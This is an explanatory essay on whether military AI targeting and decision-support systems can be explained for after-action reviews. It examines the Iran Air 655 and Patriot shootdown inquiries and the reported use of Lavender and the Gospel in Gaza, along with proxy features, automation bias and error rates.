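# Can AI systems used to justify lethal force be explained well enough for after-action review?

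## What a review has to find out, and what an explanation could add

Armies and some police forces use software, usually called decision-support systems, to help decide where to direct force. These systems find objects in images, score people, merge reports or rank targets, and a person then formally decides. An after-action review is any inquiry into what happened and why when soldiers or police used force. If the wrong people were killed, the review has to establish what the system showed, how it came to show that, and whether the people who acted on it had good reason to.

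Learned models make part of that job harder. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s. The early ones relied on decision trees that people built by hand, so an investigator could read the branch that applied. Training a machine-learning model adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the criterion that results. Engineers can fit a simpler, readable model to the opaque model's outputs and study that. Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that the simpler model only approximates the original, and she cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding".

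An opaque model is only one reason a review can fail. A review can also fail because nobody kept the image the model worked on, because the model worked correctly on a database entry that was ten years out of date, or because the army has all the records and will not release them. A better explanation of the model would not solve any of these problems.

### One strike, from database to damage assessment

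The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the stages of a strike under US doctrine. A building that analysts suspect of being a weapons store, for example, starts as an entry in an intelligence database. Someone nominates it as a potential target and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about it.

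Software may already be involved at this stage. A detector may have picked the building out of satellite images. A scoring model, which is how reporters describe the Israeli army's Lavender, may have rated a man who visits it. A fusion platform such as Palantir's MetaConstellation merges satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and alerts the user when the data meet a rule the user has set. A language model may have written the summary at the top of the folder. Wood and colleagues want writers to distinguish between such systems because they fail differently. A face-recognition system may mistake one person for another, while a system that listens to intercepted calls may take a harmless local expression for a threat. An investigator therefore learns very little from being told only that "AI" was involved.

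The next step, vetting, is optional. Intelligence agencies check whether the building matches its description in the folder. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily mischaracterise, or that may have both civilian and military uses, and the agencies' answer does not limit the commander's authority to strike. A board then validates the target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe how commands have worked from separate spreadsheet copies of such lists. If one command adds a building to the no-strike list and another still has last week's copy, the second command can strike the building and kill civilians, even when no AI model is involved.

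Military lawyers advise the commander and staff. Three rules of the law of war matter most for the cases that follow. Distinction forbids targeting civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to take the feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. Planners also estimate, often with software, the collateral damage from each weapon they might use, but the doctrine says that the decision to strike must not rest on those numbers alone.

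The commander then approves a prioritised list, and units receive their orders. For planned air strikes the cycle notionally takes 72 hours, and the list closes 36 hours before the flying day begins. The intelligence behind an entry may be far older than that, so under the doctrine staff are supposed to check during execution that a target is still worth striking and that they have located it accurately. A target that appears without warning goes through a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete nearly all of it, with much less coordination and approval.

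In the damage assessment after a strike, staff confirm where the weapon hit, estimate the damage, judge how well the munition worked, assess collateral damage and say whether to attack again. The assessment does not cover how the building got onto the target list.

The US military now uses one decision-support system, Maven Smart System, across many of these stages. It gathers intelligence, helps staff to develop and rank targets and, once a person approves, passes fire orders to artillery units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that it had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every US combatant command held licences by early 2026. With it, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. A later review would therefore have far fewer people who can testify about why a target looked right, but a shared system can log what its users did,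 while phone calls and slides leave only fragments. According to an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, digital logs could make evidence easier to collect, even as opaque models make it harder to assess.

### Who asks, and how sure they have to be

People use "investigation" for inquiries with quite different aims. The table sets out the main kinds, with the American rules where those are specific.

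| Kind of review | What it is for | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Learning review | Changing how units train, plan and operate | No fixed standard; it does not judge individuals |
| Civilian harm assessment | Finding out whether an operation killed or injured civilians, and how | More likely than not |
| Command investigation | Answering what an assessment left open, or looking into misconduct that criminal investigators do not handle | Under US Army rules, the greater weight of the evidence |
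| Criminal inquiry | Deciding whether a particular person committed a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt, for a conviction |
| Outside fact-finding by UN bodies, rights groups or journalists | Establishing facts in public, often without the army's records | UN commissions commonly use "reasonable grounds to believe"; others set their own |

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) sets the US rules for civilian harm assessments. It deliberately sets a low standard of evidence, since information in war is often incomplete. Assessors can conclude that a strike probably killed civilians without examining imagery. Such a conclusion does not in itself indicate that anyone broke the law. If credible information points to a crime, the assessors must stop, preserve the evidence and call in criminal investigators.

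Assessments are also supposed to produce lessons. *DoDI 3000.17* lists identifying the causes of harm among their purposes, and *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent study of the older system, argued that assessments let forces learn from one operation to the next. When commands pass on lessons from investigations, they leave out findings about individual accountability. The minimum data that commands must keep on each case cover date, place, type of operation, munition, target description, units, platforms, casualties and lessons. Software is not on the list, so a command could fill in every item without recording that a model had nominated the target.

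Since 2025 the more basic problem has been a shortage of reviewers. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated the Pentagon's plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), it found that officials had made progress until 2025 but had since been effectively shutting parts of the plan down. According to an analysis in Just Security, the findings show that the department breached its own policy and federal law. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the staff working on the plan fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from 16 of these staff to one. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring 70 full-time posts.

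The cuts also ended military funding for a database of civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) noted that this became public on the same day that the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The military may therefore now use AI to help write reviews as well as target lists.

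### Four questions for every case

Whatever its purpose, a review of a strike or shooting that involved a decision-support system has to deal with some or all of these:

1. Did anyone use a system, and what did it show them?
2. Which inputs, software version and settings produced that output?
3. Why did those inputs give that output?
4. Was it reasonable to rely on it?

An invented example shows what it takes to answer each question. Suppose an army runs a classifier on drone images to flag trucks that carry rocket launchers. "Carries a rocket launcher" is the stated criterion, meaning what the system's makers or users say it looks for. The classifier gives a flatbed truck a score of 0.91, which is above the alert threshold of 0.80, so a red box appears on an operator's screen. The strike that follows kills a farmer who was hauling irrigation pipes.

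Records show what the operator saw and what produced it. The investigator needs the stored image, the software version, the threshold, the alert as it appeared on the screen and the log of what people did next. The screen matters because the operator may have seen a red box with no score. The investigator can also do a replay, which means running the same software on the stored inputs to reproduce the output or see how it varies. Here the replay returns 0.91, which is good evidence that the record is the right one. Even without any insight into the model, the investigator can see that a threshold of 0.95 would have produced no alert. Somebody's choice of 0.80 is therefore part of the cause, and the records should show who made it.

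None of this is possible if nobody saved the image, or if the contractor has overwritten that version of the software. The article on Just Security notes that the law of war has no explicit rule about what evidence an investigation must collect. The law also leaves states wide discretion over how they investigate.

Only the question of why the image scored 0.91 calls for an explanation of the model. The investigator blanks out parts of the image one at a time and runs it again. Without the pipes, the score is still 0.89, although an officer or an explanation tool might well have said that the image scored high because the pipes look like launch tubes. Without the row of trees beside the truck, the score drops to 0.22. She then checks the training images and finds that nearly all the launchers in them stood under trees.

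The classifier had been using trees as a proxy, a measurable feature that takes the place of the stated criterion. A proxy can work well for as long as it goes together with the real thing, and then fail when the surroundings change. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic case of an image classifier that learned from winter or European scenes and then has to find tanks in a desert. As for the pipes, they made a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually caused the output. (Real detectors are messier than this one, and methods for explaining them make errors of their own.)

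Reviewers who accepted the story about the pipes would warn crews to look out for pipes. A learning review needs the faithful account, which points to the training data and means that any truck parked beside trees is at risk until someone retrains the model. A civilian harm assessment can establish the farmer's death without examining the model. A command investigation might find that the crew had no second source for the identification, which could be enough to fault the decision whatever the classifier was doing.

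Whether it was reasonable to rely on the alert depends on what the crew knew about the system's error rate, how long they had, and whether anyone looked at the truck themselves. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may assume the software has already cross-checked everything. A high score is weak reassurance, because classifiers can give high scores to wrong answers. The legal test depends on the same facts. According to Just Security, an investigator has to establish what the users knew, or had reason to know, about the likely harm, and then decide whether the harm was a foreseen but lawful risk, an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or something that people could have foreseen and prevented.

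An explanation that an engineer produces six months later cannot change what the operator knew that morning. If the system displayed reasons at the time, they are part of the record of what it showed, whether or not they were faithful. The later discovery about the trees is relevant to judging whoever tested the classifier, chose its training images or cleared it for use in terrain that looked nothing like those images. They had weeks or months to find the fault, while the operator may have had two minutes.

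## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns: inquiries into systems with written rules

Air-defence crews relied on computers to help identify threats long before armies used machine learning. The inquiries into three shootdowns, one in 1988 and two in 2003, dealt with these older systems, whose rules programmers had written by hand.

### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from the shared civil and military airport at Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

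The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and consoles. Aegis tracked the Airbus but could not identify the type of aircraft. It gave the crew the plane's position, speed, altitude and transponder code, and they had to decide what it was. They concluded it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The transponder code, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query, mattered a great deal to that decision. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is for military aircraft, and US intelligence had linked one Mode II code, 1100, to Iranian F-14s.

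The Navy sent the ship's data tapes to its laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts recovered almost all the data from the radar, command and weapons computers. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with what the crew had reported. The crew's figures below come from a message the ship sent later on the day of the shootdown.

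| | Crew's report | Data tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | Mode II code 1100, Mode III code 6675 | Mode III code 6760 only |

Sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing, and the frigate's captain had judged it no threat. The findings overturned the Pentagon's first public account as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. It was in fact inside the corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre line of a 20-mile-wide airway.

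Fogarty traced the false Mode II code to the device that the identification supervisor used to query transponders, which accepted replies only from a set distance. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the distance setting did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. The device therefore kept accepting replies from the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the report and found this plausible, although nobody could verify the source of the signal.

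According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Another officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

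The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the man relaying tactical information began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to study the crew. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man who is sure he is watching an attack may unconsciously distort what he sees to fit it. Fogarty also allowed that the man might have read out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or mixed up the two readings himself. The tapes did not show which explanation was right.

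They did correct one witness's account. The air control supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It was at that height, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

Fogarty thought stress and a fixation on the task may have played a major role. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep its one working gun on the boats, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks. The displays also made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read successive numbers off a small console. The air-warfare officer beside the captain had such a console, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the large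 screens so that they could show altitude, and find a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft.

### What the tapes could not settle

The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about whether the false altitude had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had not answered any warning and had left an airfield that fighters used. Fogarty himself thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers.

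Better data about the aircraft would not resolve this, since the question is what one man would have done with different information. The record was also missing its most needed part, because analysts could not extract data from the display system. Nobody could determine what the captain, the air-warfare officer or the tactical action officer had done at their consoles.

Fogarty found no negligence and wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed". Crist gave the air-warfare officer a mild letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. When parts of the findings leaked, *Time* ran the headline "Blaming Men Not Machines".

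*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how the US military buys software, rejects that division. Inquiries often clear the software because the code met its specification, even if the specification didn't suit the people who had to use the software. The article traces the Vincennes disaster, among others, to a procurement process in which contractors fix the design early and operators don't try it until changes are too expensive. Fogarty's recommendations fit this argument better than his verdict on Aegis does, because if the Navy needed to redesign a display to prevent another shootdown, the old display was probably part of the cause.

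Other disputes were about blame, on which the tapes had little bearing. Fogarty held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a gunfight, and Crowe, who had given the inaccurate first account, mainly blamed Iran. The Iranian government says the US Navy provoked the fight and fired recklessly, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, and some analysts blamed an overly aggressive captain.

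### The Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

The crew identified aircraft when using Aegis, but the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classified tracks itself, so its rules contributed directly to the first shootdown of 2003.

Early on 23 March local time (22 March in the British documents, which use Greenwich time), an RAF Tornado with two men on board was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on their screen. The symbol meant that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply and fired, killing both men on the Tornado instantly.

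The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. Patriot identified hostile missiles by how they flew and by other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria while descending towards its base.

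The stated criterion was therefore "hostile anti-radiation missile", but the actual rule was closer to "anything that moves within these limits and does not answer". Flight profile was a proxy, as the trees were for the hypothetical truck classifier, but people had chosen this proxy and written it down, so the board could compare the criteria with the weapons Iraq was known to have. It concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower. The ministry's summary does not give the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

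Broad criteria make more sense when most of the objects in the sky are missiles, but in Iraq almost none were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. Because some 60 Patriot units were deployed, it estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, two million observations would have produced two false missiles.

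The board of inquiry put only part of the blame on the criteria. The Tornado's encrypted transponder mode, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit warnings did not show. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any query during the flight. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

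The missing codes may have been partly due to the battery's poor communications. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and only a narrow view of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought a wider view would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with a broken transponder. Planners had also set the return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

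The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and covered little about false alarms. If they had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command published a simpler explanation. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful for preventing another shootdown, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a classifier that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility needs another safeguard when they do.

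Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had already shown the army that Patriot misclassified tracks. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and that operators' training did not cover it. The army's classified inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills". Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had disregarded correct data on their screens, Patriot crews had learned to accept what the screen showed them, which Hawley describes as automation bias.

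McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, re-examined the Tornado case with a method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts of a system, including parts that are working properly. The method suits this case because the criteria worked as programmed and the crew followed their rules of engagement. Together with a faulty transponder, these led to two deaths.

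### The F/A-18 and the order that fired a missile

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders had tried to make such an accident less likely by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but could not launch a missile until someone made a launcher ready.

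Then the system displayed a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Analysts later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, and he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

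Central Command's public version instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the published summary gave no reason for the mistake. Hawley's own 2007 report had also described the jet as misclassified.

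The two versions call for different fixes. If Patriot tracked the jet but mislabeled it, narrower criteria might have saved White. If interference created a track where there was no aircraft, that track might still have met narrower criteria, and engineers needed to examine how the radars affected one another. Hawley's account is more specific and explains more of what happened, but his conclusion about the interceptor is an inference. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and the Pentagon kept the board's full report secret.

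The army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley called that hindsight. The crews had done what the army trained them to do, and he did not think they knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

### If a learned model had classified the Tornado

If the battery in Kuwait had used a neural network trained on radar tracks instead of written criteria, and the network had also labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, the board could still have done much of its work. It could have found the transponder fault, the missing codes, the delayed communications equipment and the gaps in training, because none of those findings required interpreting the classifier. Investigators could also still have compared recorded data with what people reported, as the Vincennes inquiry did.

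The Navy did something similar after one of its cruisers shot down an American jet during the Houthi missile attacks of recent years. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass after the first report of the engagement without ordering a ceasefire.

The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, and that the label would probably have changed if the crew had waited. Both conclusions would be weaker with a learned model. Investigators could test them by replaying the stored track with a transponder reply added, or with the next 20 seconds of the expected flight path. But the results would hold only for that track and that version of the software, whereas a written condition can guarantee that a reply protects every aircraft. Designers could restore that guarantee by keeping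 the transponder check as a fixed rule outside the model.

The finding that the criteria were too broad would be the hardest to reproduce for a trained network. The board had a written list of criteria, a reason for the list and an enemy arsenal to compare it with, but a trained network has no such list. Investigators could run the network on recordings of thousands of friendly flights and count how many it labelled as missiles. This might measure the danger even better than reading the rule, since people are poor at guessing how often a broad rule will misfire. But investigators could not learn from the count which features of the Tornado's descent had produced the label.

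They could look for the reason in the training data, which might have included missiles from all over the world but hardly any jets descending with a dead transponder. Like the pipes on the truck, that would be a plausible cause, and they would have to retrain the model with better examples to see whether the error went away. Even then, the new model might make mistakes on tracks the old one had handled correctly. By contrast, an engineer who narrows a written limit can work out in advance which tracks the change will affect.

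Written code can also allow a much more exact diagnosis than the board's. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that army investigators traced the failure to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

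## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: stated criteria and actual behaviour

The RAF board could read the criteria that led Patriot to classify a jet as a missile. Outsiders have had no such access to the two systems most often linked to Israel's bombing of Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other structures as targets. Officers who used Lavender say it scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, while the Israeli military says it is only a database.

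The Israeli military says it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021, and +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* examined the system in November 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count targets produced, not strikes. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

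According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel's proposed targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told reporters that power targets are civilian structures, which the army bombs to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is right, a strike on such a building could be unlawful even if the Gospel labelled the building exactly as its users intended. An explanation of the output would not reveal this fault, which would lie in the category.

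### What six officers said about Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article for +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm Abraham's. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

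In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander. Analysts had to gather evidence of his rank, find out where he lived and know when he was at home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It had not kept track of the junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

The developers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which characteristics, or features, these people shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The published examples of features come from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Sariel wrote that people would choose the features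 at first and that the machine would later find its own. But he described a "target machine" without naming Lavender, so Lavender may not have used these features.

Anyone Lavender scored above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak the list had 37,000 names. The threshold changed over time. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because their superiors kept shouting for more.

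About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a female voice meant the system had made a mistake, but this check could not reveal whether Lavender had marked the wrong man.

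A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted officers when a marked man came home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The officers disagreed on the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved automatic use of the lists only after about two weeks, so it is unclear how many strikes resulted from that approval.

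### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the officers' account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also denied that the database is a list of people it may attack, and rejected outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

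The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June and last updated it in October 2026. Under its procedures, only a trained human analyst can identify a target. The analyst must show that a person belongs to an organised armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities, or that an object makes an effective contribution to military action. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, with advice from other professions and an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

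According to the IDF, the Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, using the underlying sources and any other relevant ones. Lavender organises intelligence that analysts have already assessed. The IDF says it regularly updates and verifies this data, and that nobody becomes a target merely by being in the database. In its view, both tools reduce mistakes because analysts see more of the relevant information.

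Much of the IDF's account could be true even if the officers are right, because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF gives no figures for how long analysts spent on each name or how many suggestions they rejected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, but notes that the model's parameters are unknown.

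The accounts conflict on prediction, however. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200 about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Abraham obtained footage in which the same officer says his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or one built on the same technology. Whichever tool it was, the talk is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, unless the army stopped using it before the war.

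The military's wording has also varied. Dawn quotes an earlier statement that the Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In 2025 the military told The National (*Data-driven deaths*) that Lavender "creates a recommendation" about whom an officer should look into, and called it "a rules-based machine" that does not create its own rules.

Investigators could read a system's written rules, as the RAF board did with Patriot's, but the officers describe a model that learned from examples. Investigators would need the software even to find out which kind of system it was. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims until the IDF gives them access.

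### What 90% of 37,000 could mean

If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants, the figure given by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. But a much less accurate list could also have produced the 90% result. Everything in the table is invented except the 37,000 names and the 90%.

| Assumption | Wrong names out of 37,000 |
|---|---|
| The sample result holds exactly for the whole list | 3,700 |
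| Staff checked 300 names, found 270 correct, and only chance separates the sample from the list | About 2,400 to 5,000 |
| Of those 270 "correct" names, 30 were police or rescue workers | 7,400 |
| Staff took the sample when the list had 20,000 names; a lower threshold then added 17,000, of which 60% were correct | 8,800 |

Sampling error is fairly small, about 3.4 percentage points either way for a sample of 300. What the staff counted as correct matters more. Abraham writes in one place that they tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and in another that 10% of the targets were not members of its military wing. These criteria differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a policeman might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

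The threshold matters because, if the scores are at all informative, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be militants than people above it. In the table's last row, each name on the original list had a 10% chance of being wrong and each added name had a 40% chance. Nearly a quarter of the combined list would be wrong, even though the staff had sampled honestly and calculated correctly. If they instead took the sample at a low threshold and the army later raised it, the list would have become more accurate.

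The sample may also have missed the mistake that B. thought was the most common. A militant would give his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, and the army would then bomb that person's house. If the staff checked only whether the name belonged to a militant, they would have counted such a case as correct. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its errors.

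None of these numbers is a death toll. B. said that the army "took out thousands of people", but Abraham gives no figure for how many of the 37,000 marked people the army attacked. Some strikes also killed families when the target was not at home.

One argument for Lavender is that people make mistakes too. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testing his claim would require the error rate of analysts who did the same work without Lavender, and neither he nor the IDF has given one.

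Even a lower error rate can produce more wrongful deaths. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel suppose that AI cuts the share of misidentifications by 90%. If the army also finds and attacks 300 times as many targets, it misidentifies 30 times as many people.

### From "operative" to "resembles people labelled operatives"

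The officers described Lavender's criterion as being active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A trained model's actual criterion depends on its training examples. According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the 2023 talk used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where people have confirmed some members of a group and know little about everyone else.

The algorithm learns to distinguish confirmed members from the rest of the population, which includes unidentified members. It therefore estimates how likely a person is to be on the confirmed list. This ranks people as well as estimating actual membership would, provided the confirmed members are typical of all members. But intelligence agencies do not find militants at random. If they mostly find men who are careless with their phones or related to other suspects, the model would give high scores to civilians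 with the same habits or family ties.

The method can work well with representative examples and careful checking, so Human Rights Watch is too sweeping when it says that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But there is some evidence that Lavender's examples were poor. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of whom were civil defence workers, who carry out rescues. A rescue worker could then look like a militant because their pattern of calls resembled another rescue worker's.

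B. separately said that when the army lowered the threshold, Lavender began to flag civil defence staff and police officers. The two accounts are consistent, but they come from the same small group of witnesses. They could also mean that the army had decided to treat such people as operatives, in which case the model's output matched what its users had asked for. Legal scholar Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that widening the category in this way undermines the principle of distinction.

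The war may also have made the features less reliable. In peacetime, a man who keeps changing his phone and address may have something to hide. After October 2023, nearly everyone in Gaza had to leave home, and people lost their phones or lent them to relatives. If Lavender used these features, ordinary displaced families would have looked more like militants, much as the hypothetical truck looked like a launcher because it was parked beside trees. But no public evidence shows that Lavender gave weight to phone and address changes during the war, or that it failed to allow for displacement.

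Investigators with access to the software and data could remove civil defence workers from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether police and rescue workers fell below the threshold. They could also compare the same displaced people's scores from September and December 2023. If the scores had hardly changed, the worry that changes of phone and address raised them would be mistaken. Analysts who could not see the scores could recheck the original sample against evidence that Lavender had never used, such as captured membership records, and count civilian employees separately.

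Levy's study is more pessimistic, arguing that even officials with the raw intelligence could not reconstruct why such a system nominated someone, because the output may depend on correlations among millions of variables. That may be true of the complete reasoning behind one person's score, but the tests above would not require reconstructing it. They look at how scores change across many people when the training data or inputs change.

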